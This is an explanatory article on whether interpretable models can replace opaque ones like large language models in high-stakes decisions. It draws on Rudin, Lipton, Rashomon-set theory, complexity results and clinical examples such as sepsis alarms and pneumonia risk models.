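# Can an AI system be more interpretable than a large language model? Transparency in high-stakes use

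## What it means for one system to be more interpretable than another

Interpretability is the degree to which a given person can understand, for a given purpose, how an AI system arrives at its outputs. The question has become pressing with large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks with billions of learned numbers. Developers train them to predict text, then tune them to answer questions and carry out tasks. Nobody can fully follow how an LLM reaches a given answer. Some researchers and companies say that people can understand other designs, and that decisions on health, liberty, credit or physical safety should rest on those designs. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) made an influential case for that position.

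Rudin calls predictions "high-stakes" when they "deeply impact human lives". Her examples include people wrongly denied parole and a pollution model that rated highly polluted air as safe to breathe. Health care qualifies because clinical errors caused by flawed or misunderstood AI advice can threaten a life, as *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study with cardiovascular health professionals, points out. A workable test is whether a mistake can do someone serious harm that is hard to undo. The stakes depend on the decision, so the same LLM needs this kind of scrutiny when it suggests a drug dose but not when it drafts a birthday message.

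### How an LLM turns text into a prediction

An LLM's software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions, so that the list for "bank" can take in the fact that "river" came earlier. A second component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), then transforms the list at each position separately. Both components add their results to a running total. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer of a standard transformer, the design behind most LLMs, as

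$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the set of lists that enters layer $\ell$, $h'_\ell$ is that set after attention has added its output, and $h_\ell$ is the set passed to the next layer. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the computation again to produce the next.

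A model's weights are the learned numbers inside its attention and MLP components, and they normally stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are the temporary numbers it computes for a particular text. Anyone who has the weights can reproduce every activation and check every multiplication, but they still won't know why the model preferred one word to another. Barez and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Developers choose the architecture, the data and the training procedure, and the procedure sets the weights.

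The parts of a neural network also aren't labeled by function. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons and attention heads each respond to several unrelated things, and that whole layers are too coarse to be very useful units of analysis. It also describes a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves, whereas a person would add and carry. Researchers had access to every weight, but they understood the method only in retrospect.

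### Disclosure and understanding

Transparency concerns what is open to inspection, or what a developer discloses, whether or not anyone understands it. Publishing an LLM's weights therefore makes it more transparent but leaves it about as hard to understand as before. *Stop comparing spells*, an article on reasoning in medicine, makes this point about a neural network that predicts sepsis, which it describes as interpretable "only in the trivial sense that we can trace the computation".

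A model can also be simple enough to understand but kept secret. For example, a company may sell a risk score that any clerk could work out on paper, but not disclose the formula. Rudin uses "black box" both for functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and for proprietary ones. Both kinds of model are opaque because people cannot follow how they get from input to output, but disclosure helps only with secrecy. The field uses "transparency" more loosely. *Who moved my scan?* reports that, among people concerned with AI in health care, some treat transparency as a rather passive characteristic of a system and others tie it to the training data and the architecture.

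Where people cannot follow a model directly, they often ask for an explanation of it. A post hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's behaviour that a separate method produces afterwards. One common method alters a single case slightly, many times over, records how the model's score moves, and fits a small linear formula to the results. Intrinsic interpretability rests on parts of the model's own computation, which its designers have made readable. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, offer a test for telling the two apart: the readable parts must lie on the path of the computation, so that modifying them directly alters the output. An additive model passes. Its score is

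$$F(x) = f_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots$$

where $f_0$ is a constant and each $f_i$ is a curve for one input, such as age or blood pressure. Redraw the age curve and the scores change, because the curve is part of the model. Redraw the small linear formula from the post hoc method and the original model goes on exactly as before.

The line between intrinsic and post hoc interpretability is not perfectly sharp. By the same test, research that intervenes on the internal components of a finished LLM is post hoc, though Gao and colleagues grant that this gives a more faithful account of local behaviour than looking from outside does. They also class as intrinsic some designs that let part of the information bypass the readable components, giving up some of the guarantee for better performance. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) note in *Explainability of Large Language Models* that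 many authors reserve "explainability" for post hoc methods and "interpretability" for models that need none, while others use the two words interchangeably.

### Three senses of understanding a model

Describing a model as readable by design does not specify what a reader can do with it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguished three forms of transparency, using the word to mean an understanding of how a model works rather than disclosure.

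A model is *simulatable* if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. A person can do this with a list of three if-then rules but not with billions of weights. Simulatability also depends on how much of the model each prediction uses. A decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, may have thousands of branches while any one patient passes through ten of them, so a doctor could follow a single prediction without mastering the whole tree. Researchers have no agreed way to measure simulatability. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) mentions an earlier experiment that measured how far off people were when they estimated a linear model's output, while the paper's own survey counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions about what a formula would produce.

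*Decomposability* requires that each input, parameter and calculation make intuitive sense by itself. A branch of a decision tree, for example, might represent "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton warned against taking such interpretations at face value. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency, so a positive weight does not show that vaccines cause flu.

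*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the learning procedure, not the trained model. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training converges on a unique solution. Lipton found no comparable guarantee that deep learning's training methods would work on a new problem.

These senses can conflict, which is why Lipton denied that linear models are strictly more interpretable than deep networks. Nobody can simulate a linear model with many thousands of inputs. To approach a network's accuracy, a linear model may also need inputs so heavily engineered that they mean little individually, whereas a network can use raw data that people recognise. An LLM is somewhat interpretable in this last sense, because its inputs are ordinary text, but very little in the others. Lipton advised anyone who calls a model interpretable to define the term and show that the model meets the definition.

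### Checking an explanation against the model

People can also understand an explanation and still be misled by it. An explanation is faithful if it agrees with what the model computes. For example, a bank's system might refuse a loan and give low income as the reason. If raising the income on the application, with everything else unchanged, does not change the score, the explanation is probably unfaithful, however sensible it sounded. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, and argued that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Faithfulness is hard to establish because researchers have only indirect tests of it. These tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary with the task and the model. The thesis *Enhancing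 Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats this problem as unsolved.

Explaining how a model works internally requires experiments on its internals. One such experiment is ablation, which means switching off part of a network, or fixing it at a constant, to see what depends on it. A circuit is a small set of units and connections said to carry out one behaviour. The textbook example is a circuit that continues repeated sequences, such as by predicting C after A B C A B. In a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs, one attention head copies the identity of the previous token into each position, so the position of C carries the information "preceded by B". At the second B, a head in the next layer attends to that position and raises the probability of C.

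According to Barez and colleagues, these two kinds of head suffice for the behaviour in the small model, and ablation experiments confirm that the second kind helps the model pick up patterns from its context. By this standard, a circuit is faithful if the behaviour degrades when researchers remove the circuit and persists when they leave only the circuit active. Large networks often have several routes to the same answer, so a part may have been in use even if ablating it changes nothing.

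### One hospital alarm, four people

Each of these tests requires someone to understand the system. Zhou and Danks, whose argument appears in *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025), hold that interpretability is relative to an audience, such as engineers, users or the people affected, and to that audience's goals, rather than intrinsic to the model.

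An AI system can warn clinicians of sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's faulty response to an infection. In severe cases, the risk of dying in hospital rises by as much as 7.6% with each hour's delay in giving antibiotics, according to earlier research cited in *Improved Interpretability Without Performance Reduction in a Sepsis Prediction Risk Score*. One health system began using a deep-learning tool called Sepsis Watch in routine care on 5 November 2018, according to *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*. Such a tool might report that the patient in Bed 4 has a 73% probability of sepsis within six hours, even though the patient looks stable.

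The developer needs to know whether the score tracks real signs of decline or a spurious pattern in the training data. Finding out takes access to the weights and the data, a breakdown of errors by patient type, and a lot of time.

A clinician with only minutes to spare wants to know why the tool flagged this patient. A short list of the measurements that raised the score may be enough, provided it is faithful to how the tool produced that score. But the amount of explanation clinicians want varies. One interviewee in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, would open the explanation only when the prediction conflicted with their own judgement. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, one nurse saw less need for a complex explanation when a tool allocates beds than when it helps diagnose pneumonia, and another thought junior staff needed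 explanations more than senior staff did.

The patient needs to hear in everyday words what the score means, how far to rely on it and whether it changes any treatment choices. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* lists these needs for patients in its own field. Weights and curves don't help with them. Much depends on the clinician, who cannot properly explain a decision without knowing what the output is based on, a problem that *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* raises. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) warns that a design centred on the clinician may also leave the patient out of the explanation altogether.

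A regulator has little interest in a single patient's case. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), policymakers rely on summaries of a whole system's fairness or compliance. For a sepsis alarm, that would mean evidence on how often it misses sepsis and in which patients, whether it performs as well in other hospitals, and who is responsible for mistakes, as well as any explanation the law requires.

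A redesign could therefore make the alarm far more interpretable for its developer but no more interpretable for the other three. Orgad and colleagues give a similar example of a radiologist, who needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, not which pixels were active.

### The same job

A fair comparison also holds the task fixed. One simple sepsis score that hospitals already have, qSOFA, counts three bedside signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. It can be fairly compared with a deep-learning sepsis alarm, because both take facts about a patient and return a warning. qSOFA is easier to understand than an LLM, but comparing it with an LLM's full range of uses makes no sense, because those include tasks qSOFA can't do, such as writing a discharge letter.

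A fair comparison must test both systems in the same setting. Intensive care units assess patients more often than ordinary wards do and see much more sepsis, so a readable model's success in intensive care doesn't establish that it can replace an opaque one on the wards. The methods should also be about the same age. Rudin asks whether anyone would think it fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep-learning model from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate.

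This argument does not always favour the LLM. If a hospital uses an LLM only to estimate the probability of sepsis, its ability to write letters is irrelevant, and the ten-line score is a fair alternative. But if an LLM extracts the score's inputs from doctors' notes, the comparison must include both the LLM and the score. People can read only the score, so the combined system does not meet Lipton's criterion of decomposability at the inputs.

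The alternatives to an ordinary LLM fall into three families. The first is small models for structured data, which work on tables of named measurements and include rule lists, point scores and additive models. They can replace an LLM when the task is to predict something from such a table, but Gao and colleagues judge simple models like these insufficient for complex language tasks.

Another family is language models that developers train to be readable and that aim to still do everything other language models do. Gao and colleagues sort these by design. Some give each computation an explicit mathematical form, and some tie internal variables to human concepts. Others keep different kinds of information in separate parts of the model's representation, or split the network into modules with a visible routing step. Still others are trained so that most connections or activations are inactive.

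The remaining family includes networks that are not transformers, symbolic systems that apply explicit rules, and hybrids, such as those in which an LLM handles the language and a readable component makes the decision. Systems in this family are not necessarily more interpretable than an LLM, since a network with a different architecture can have just as many unlabelled weights as a transformer.

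## Arguments and theorems about simple and complex models

Rudin argues against opaque models on the grounds that explanations of them are unreliable. She uses "explanation" to mean a second model that reproduces most of the first one's behaviour. If the second model agreed with the first on every input, she reasons, it would equal the first, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, for example, it is wrong in the other 10%, and readers cannot tell whether their case is one of those. Because they can't rely on the explanation, they have no grounds for relying on the black box either. Rudin concludes that, for high-stakes decisions, developers should use models that need no separate explanation.

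### Does a simpler explanation have to be wrong?

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) contains a formal version of Rudin's central step. It measures the complexity of a model $f$ by $K(f)$, the length of the shortest computer program that computes it, known as Kolmogorov complexity. If an explanation $g$ satisfies

$$K(g) < K(f) - c$$

where $c$ is a constant fixed by the choice of programming language, then $f(x) \neq g(x)$ for at least one input $x$. The reason is simple. If $g$ matched $f$ everywhere, the short program for $g$ would also compute $f$, and $f$ would not be as complex as it seemed.

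The theorem guarantees only that a simpler explanation will disagree with the model on at least one input, which might be an unrealistic one, such as a patient aged 140. It also measures the complexity of the function, not the number of weights. Even a huge network may compute something that a short program could compute, and then a short explanation can match it perfectly. For example, "it adds and wraps around" predicts the output of the small transformer that learned clock arithmetic wherever the network gets the sum right, though it doesn't describe the Fourier transforms inside.

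Rudin's separate objection, that a second model can imitate the first model's outputs while using different information, covers such cases. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all, beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. Her objection is about faithfulness and would apply even if the second model reproduced the outputs perfectly.

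But an explanation can be accurate without imitating the whole model. Rudin herself describes a lender whose model contains hundreds of grounds for refusal, each a short combination of facts, such as "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades". The model refuses any applicant who meets that description, whatever else is in the file. That reason is exactly true, even though it leaves out the other grounds and is far shorter than the model.

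A partial account can therefore be true and sufficient for a purpose, in this case telling an applicant why the lender refused. The lender can read the reason off the rules, because the rules are the model. This is harder with an opaque model such as a neural network, because someone would have to establish that no other entry on the form could have reversed the refusal.

An accurate explanation can also give too little information. In an example from Rudin, a heat map of the pixels that affected an image classifier looks essentially the same whether the label is "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute". She raises a different problem with counterfactual explanations, which give a change that would have reversed a decision, such as a loan applicant owing $1,000 less. The explanation may be correct, but another change might be easier for the applicant, and the lender doesn't know which one is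 easier.

Rudin's argument is strongest against explanations that imitate a model and are wrong in places nobody can identify, but it doesn't show that every explanation shorter than the model is false.

### Whether accuracy has to suffer

Rudin's conclusion also depends on interpretable models being about as accurate as opaque ones. A readable sepsis alarm that missed more cases than an opaque one would put patients at greater risk. She calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. Her claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful inputs, where she reports that deep networks often do no better than logistic regression or short lists of rules once analysts have prepared the data well.

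She draws partly on her own work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped the team much more, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen. The team's most accurate final models were sparse, meaning they had few terms. Comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset would not reveal this benefit, although one team's experience can't show how often it occurs.

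Rudin accepts that some high-stakes task might require a complete black box, but says she has never encountered such a task. Her policy proposals are therefore narrower than her paper's title. One would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

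Why should simple models keep up at all? Rudin's answer uses an idea that the statistician Leo Breiman named after *Rashomon*, Kurosawa's film in which four characters describe the same crimes in conflicting ways. Many different models can likewise describe the same data about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as

$$\hat{R}_{\mathrm{set}}(\mathcal{F}, \theta) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \leq \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \}$$

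Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models being considered, $\hat{L}(f)$ is the average loss of model $f$ on the training data, $\hat{f}$ is the model in the class with the lowest average loss, and $\theta$ is the extra loss the analyst will tolerate. For example, if loss is the error rate, the best model errs on 10% of cases, and $\theta$ is one percentage point, then the set contains every model in the class that errs on at most 11% of them.

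The informal argument is that a large set of good models probably includes a simple one. The theorem makes this precise for a complex class $\mathcal{F}_2$ that contains a simpler class $\mathcal{F}_1$. It assumes that every model in the complex class's Rashomon set has a simple model within some small distance $\delta$, and that the loss is smooth, so a small change to a model changes its loss only slightly. If we pack the Rashomon set with as many non-overlapping balls of radius $\delta$ as will fit, each ball contains at least one simple model, so the set contains at least as many simple models as balls. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) concludes that a larger Rashomon set contains more of these simpler models.

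Semenova and colleagues also give an artificial example in which the simple models are drawn at random from 100,000 complex ones. If 1% of the complex models are good, a sample of 526 is enough for a 99% probability that the best simple model performs close to the best complex one. If 5% are good, 104 is enough, but if only 0.1% are good, the sample needs 5,156 models. Real simple models aren't a random sample of complex ones, as the researchers point out, but the example shows why the size of the set of good models matters.

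Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, traces large Rashomon sets to noise. When two people with identical records can have different outcomes, no model predicts perfectly, and flexible models tend to do worse on new cases. Analysts then have to use a simpler class of models, in which a larger share perform about equally well. She thinks Breiman saw a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy because he compared complex models with plain linear ones and with the decision trees that a 1984 algorithm could find. Unlike a plain linear model, an additive model can let the risk of reoffending fall with age and then level off.

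The theorem does not apply if either assumption fails. The simple models may all cluster in one part of the complex class, far from the good models, so even a large Rashomon set may contain none of them. Or the loss may change abruptly between similar models, so that a simple model very close to a good one still performs badly. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are not easy to verify across the methods and datasets people use. They suggest looking instead for an indirect sign, which is that several quite different algorithms reach similar accuracy. The Rashomon set may then be large, and a search for a simple model may be worthwhile.

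In these theorems, a "simple" class of models is one that has fewer members or is less flexible by standard statistical measures. Such a class could still consist of formulas nobody can read, so the analyst has to choose a simple class that is also readable and then check that it comes close enough to the complex one.

Even when a good simple model exists, somebody has to find it. Rudin writes the search as

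$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f \text{ misclassifies case } i] + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{size}(f) \right)$$

where $n$ is the number of training cases and size might be the number of rules. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a rule earns its place only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Problems of this type are computationally hard in general. Older methods avoided the difficulty by adding rules one at a time, and Rudin says they might use 200 conditions where five would have been as accurate. That would make simple models look worse than they are.

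### Why the argument does not carry over to open-ended text

In her 2025 paper, Rudin limits the argument's scope. She classes image recognition and language processing as "non-noisy" because the input determines the answer, such as whether a picture contains a chair. She says that in such problems the Rashomon effect may not exist to the same extent, and that very complex neural networks now dominate.

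Her category fits some language tasks better than others. Whether a discharge letter mentions penicillin usually has one right answer, but the same opening of a letter can continue in many ways. By her definition, the next-word prediction task that developers train LLMs on is therefore noisy. But the argument also requires a class of readable models that come close to the good complex ones, and nobody has identified such a class for open-ended text. An older survey, *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020), found that decision trees built to approximate neural networks grow quite large and are hard to extend to images, audio or natural language.

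Bressan and Cesa-Bianchi (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, give a reason not to assume that making a model slightly larger will always make it slightly more accurate. They study when a small combination of basic concepts can approximate a target concept, and prove that exactly one of three cases holds. The basic concepts may be unable to approximate the target to arbitrary accuracy. They may be able to, but with no general limit on how large the combination must grow as the required accuracy rises. Or a single fixed size may be enough for every level of accuracy and every distribution of data. Which case holds depends on the target and the basic concepts, so the existence of a readable model for predicting sepsis risk is little evidence of whether a readable model could write a discharge letter.

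The Rashomon set is also defined using a single loss, and an LLM's average loss is a poor guide to its behaviour in a particular high-stakes use. Two opaque LLMs could predict text almost equally well on average, and so belong to the same Rashomon set, yet disagree about a drug dose because sentences about that drug make up a tiny share of the text.

Some evidence suggests that the idea extends beyond tabular data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) argues that deep networks for vision also have Rashomon sets, because versions redesigned to be more interpretable matched the accuracy of the originals. One of these designs classifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures. Its final step is readable, but an ordinary deep network determines which parts count as similar. The evidence therefore supports adding readable components to a large model, but doesn't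 show that a small model could replace it.

None of these difficulties arises when an LLM only turns a table of measurements into a risk estimate. In that case, the Rashomon argument gives a hospital good reason to look for a simpler model.

### When a readable form grows too large

Even a model with a readable form can be too large to understand. Lipton concluded that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, because a small neural network may be more transparent than a long enough list of rules. He granted that a "reasonable" time to work through a model is subjective, but human capacity is so limited that the range of plausible answers isn't very wide.

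A full binary decision tree with 20 yes-or-no questions on every path has $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ leaves, the endpoints where it gives an answer. A clinician can follow one patient through the 20 questions in a minute or two, but an auditor who checked one leaf per second without a break would need about 12 days.

This objection refutes any claim that trees or additive models are interpretable whatever their size, but it is much weaker against Rudin's position. She describes her simple models as small enough to fit on an index card or a piece of paper, and her search formula penalizes every extra rule. The two disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, because on both views a claim of interpretability has to specify the model's size as well as its type.

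### How hard a model is for a computer to question

Software can search a decision tree with a million leaves, so an auditor doesn't have to read them all. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues therefore compare models by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about them. They consider models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output, and define several questions about a single decision.

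*Minimum change required* is the problem of determining whether flipping at most $k$ inputs would reverse the decision. *Minimum sufficient reason* is the problem of determining whether fixing some set of at most $k$ inputs guarantees the decision, whatever the values of the others. For example, an alarm might sound when a patient has at least two of the three qSOFA signs. If a patient has fast breathing and low blood pressure but a normal mental state, removing either sign would silence the alarm, so the minimum change is one. The smallest sufficient reason is the pair of signs, since the alarm sounds whatever the patient's mental state.

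With three inputs, a clerk could answer both questions by listing all eight possible patients. With 100 inputs there are about $10^{30}$, so a computer needs a shortcut. Whether one exists depends on the type of model:

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial time | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
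| Checking a proposed sufficient reason | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Counting the inputs that give a "yes" when some are fixed | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial time" means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which computer scientists treat as manageable. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in every case, and most researchers believe there is none. For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can quickly confirm a "no" answer, for instance by checking a counterexample, but not a "yes". $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problems would probably remain hard even for a computer that could solve NP problems instantly. #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions, and researchers widely believe its hardest problems are harder still.

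A linear model's decisions are easy to analyze because each input raises or lowers the score by a fixed amount. To find the smallest change that would reverse a decision, a program ranks the inputs by how strongly they support that decision and flips the strongest first. In a neural network, flipping one input can alter the effect of another, so no such ranking exists in general.

The results largely support the common view that trees and linear models are easier to explain than neural networks, with some exceptions. Counting is as hard for linear models as for networks by this classification, but a program can approximate the count efficiently for a linear model and, under standard assumptions, can't for a network. Between trees and linear models, neither is always easier to explain than the other. In a tree, the tests along a patient's path always form a sufficient reason, but a much shorter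 one may exist, and finding the shortest is NP-complete.

The table also supports the worry about partial explanations. A sufficient reason is the kind of short, exactly true explanation a loan applicant might want. A computer can always verify one efficiently for a tree or a linear model, but verifying one for a neural network is hard in the worst case, so a bank might have a correct reason and be unable to prove it.

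It is less clear what these results imply for a particular model. If the standard beliefs about these classes are right, no efficient method handles every network of a given type, but the network a hospital has bought may not be one of the hard ones. A model that is easy for a computer to analyse can also be hard for a person to understand. A linear model with 100,000 inputs falls in the easiest class for both of the main questions, but nobody could keep it in mind. Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability. They point out that their ranking depends on which questions one asks, and that all of these questions concern single decisions, not a model's overall behaviour.

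Depth also affects how hard a network is to interpret, but showing this takes finer tools because the hardness results already apply to networks with only a few layers. Under a further assumption about complexity classes, Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the smallest change to an input that would alter the decision is easier for a restricted type of network with six layers than for one with 36. Later work extends the approach to other models. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies models that combine the predictions of many smaller ones, and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) studies additive models. The 2020 theorems of Barceló and colleagues cover single yes-or-no decisions, so they don't apply to an LLM's open-ended answers.

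### Trusting a model on its record

A hospital could judge a model only by how well it has performed, without looking inside it. The bioethicist Alex John London defended a position of this type in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it was effective. London thinks a diagnostic system should likewise be tested carefully for its accuracy in a defined use. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that people usually want interpretability for some further purpose, such as detecting discrimination, and can often pursue that purpose by other means. For instance, an auditor could compare error rates between groups without understanding the model. In 2021 Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argued that a doctor can be justified in believing an opaque system's output if validation and a history of successful use show that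 the process behind it is reliable, though they did not think this settled what the doctor should do next.

Lipton had already argued that if trusting a model just means being confident that it will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model has earned trust and interpretability serves no purpose. He also observed that human decision-makers meet none of his three standards of transparency; for example, nobody can step through the calculations in a doctor's brain.

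Developers typically test a model on data randomly held out from the dataset used to train it, so a good score shows only that the model works on similar data. Rudin cites a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which described the type of X-ray machine rather than the patient's lungs. Test images from the same source would contain the same clue, so the network could score well and then fail when a hospital changed its equipment.

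A defender of reliability could fairly reply that the hospital should have tested the network on other machines. But testers can only check the changes they think of, and seeing that a model relies on the word "portable" would tell them at once what to worry about. Rudin concedes that even a post hoc explanation would have revealed the problem, so her example supports examining models more than replacing them.

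A model's past accuracy can also mislead once people respond to the model. Lipton describes borrowers who ask for higher credit limits while spending the same amount. This improves their debt ratio, and so their credit score, without making them any more able to repay. The score becomes less informative than its record suggests. Interpretability does not prevent this, since by Lipton's account the credit-scoring company FICO chose its type of model partly because it was interpretable. Rudin answers that a well-designed score would be one people could improve only by becoming more creditworthy, though such a score would be hard to design.

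The reliability argument is weakest when one person disputes one decision. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of them, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms contain at least one error. A good overall accuracy rate doesn't help a prisoner whose form contains an error. Giving him a copy of the entries would let him find the mistake, even if the formula stayed secret. But he couldn't tell whether the mistake had changed his score. He could work that out himself if the score came from three short rules.

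Judges have a similar difficulty. COMPAS doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime, so a judge has to combine that with the score, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know it is left out. Evidence of reliability may be enough for someone who will follow a score unchanged in the setting where developers tested it. But a judge who has to adjust the score for missing facts also needs to know which facts it already includes and how much they count.

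## Small transparent models against opaque ones in medicine, justice and credit

The theorems about simple models don't establish how often a good one exists for a real decision. For predictions from tables of measurements, researchers have tested this by training readable and opaque models on the same records and comparing their errors. The readable models are mostly additive models, point scores and short lists of rules.

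### How the readable models work

An additive model for a yes-or-no outcome usually adds its scores on a scale called log odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, predicted deaths from pneumonia with a model of the form

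$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of death, $\beta_0$ is a baseline, each $f_j$ is a curve for one input, and each $f_{ij}$ is a grid of scores for a pair of inputs. The software fits the single curves first. It then ranks every possible pair by how much of the remaining error it would explain, and keeps the best few. With 46 inputs there were 1,035 possible pairs, and the final model used ten.

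Take an invented patient, a woman of 86 with asthma and a diastolic blood pressure of 45, which is low:

| Term | Score |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 |
| Diastolic blood pressure 45 | +1.00 |
| Asthma | −0.30 |
| All other terms together | 0.00 |
| Total | −1.15 |

Her predicted probability of death is $1/(1+e^{1.15})$, or about 24%. The baseline and the age score are from Caruana and colleagues, and the blood-pressure score is the highest they report for readings that low. The size of the asthma score is made up, but they found that it was negative. Anyone reading the table can see that her blood pressure matters most and that the model treats her asthma as lowering her risk. With a neutral blood-pressure reading, her risk would fall to about 10%.

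A point score is a simpler version in which each feature adds a small whole number of points. Doctors use one called 2HELPS2B to estimate the risk of a seizure from an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. A previous seizure counts for one point, brief rhythmic discharges count for two, and four other features of the recording count for one each. A patient with a previous seizure and brief rhythmic discharges has three points, for a 50% risk. One more point raises the risk to 73.1%, and one fewer lowers it to 26.9%. Each point adds 1 to the log odds, so the score is an additive model that a doctor can work out without a calculator.

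An algorithm chose the items and points for the 2HELPS2B score. Rudin reports that the score is as accurate as black-box models, that researchers validated it on 2,111 patients from several centres, and that EEG monitoring time per patient fell by 63.6%. An equally accurate opaque score might have saved as much time, so the saving supports using a score but doesn't show that the score had to be readable.

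A rule list involves no addition at all. The reader goes down the list and stops at the first rule that fits the case.

### The pneumonia patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s, a project across several institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an additive model that uses straight lines instead of curves. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

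The project still chose logistic regression over the networks for use on patients. Another method it was testing produced explicit rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. Asthmatics did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A model that used this pattern to decide who needed a hospital bed would send asthmatics home without the care that had lowered their risk.

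The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to fix it, such as retraining without the asthma input. But they had found the problem only because a different model expressed it as a readable rule, and they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might rate pregnancy as protective. Logistic regression had made the same mistake about asthma, but a researcher could correct it by changing a single weight.

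Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the project's datasets with newer additive models. It covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. They also tried a much larger task, which was to predict whether a discharged patient would be back in hospital within 30 days, using 195,901 patients for training and 3,956 inputs. The AUCs were:

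| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive, single inputs only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive, with some pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (opaque) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (opaque) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

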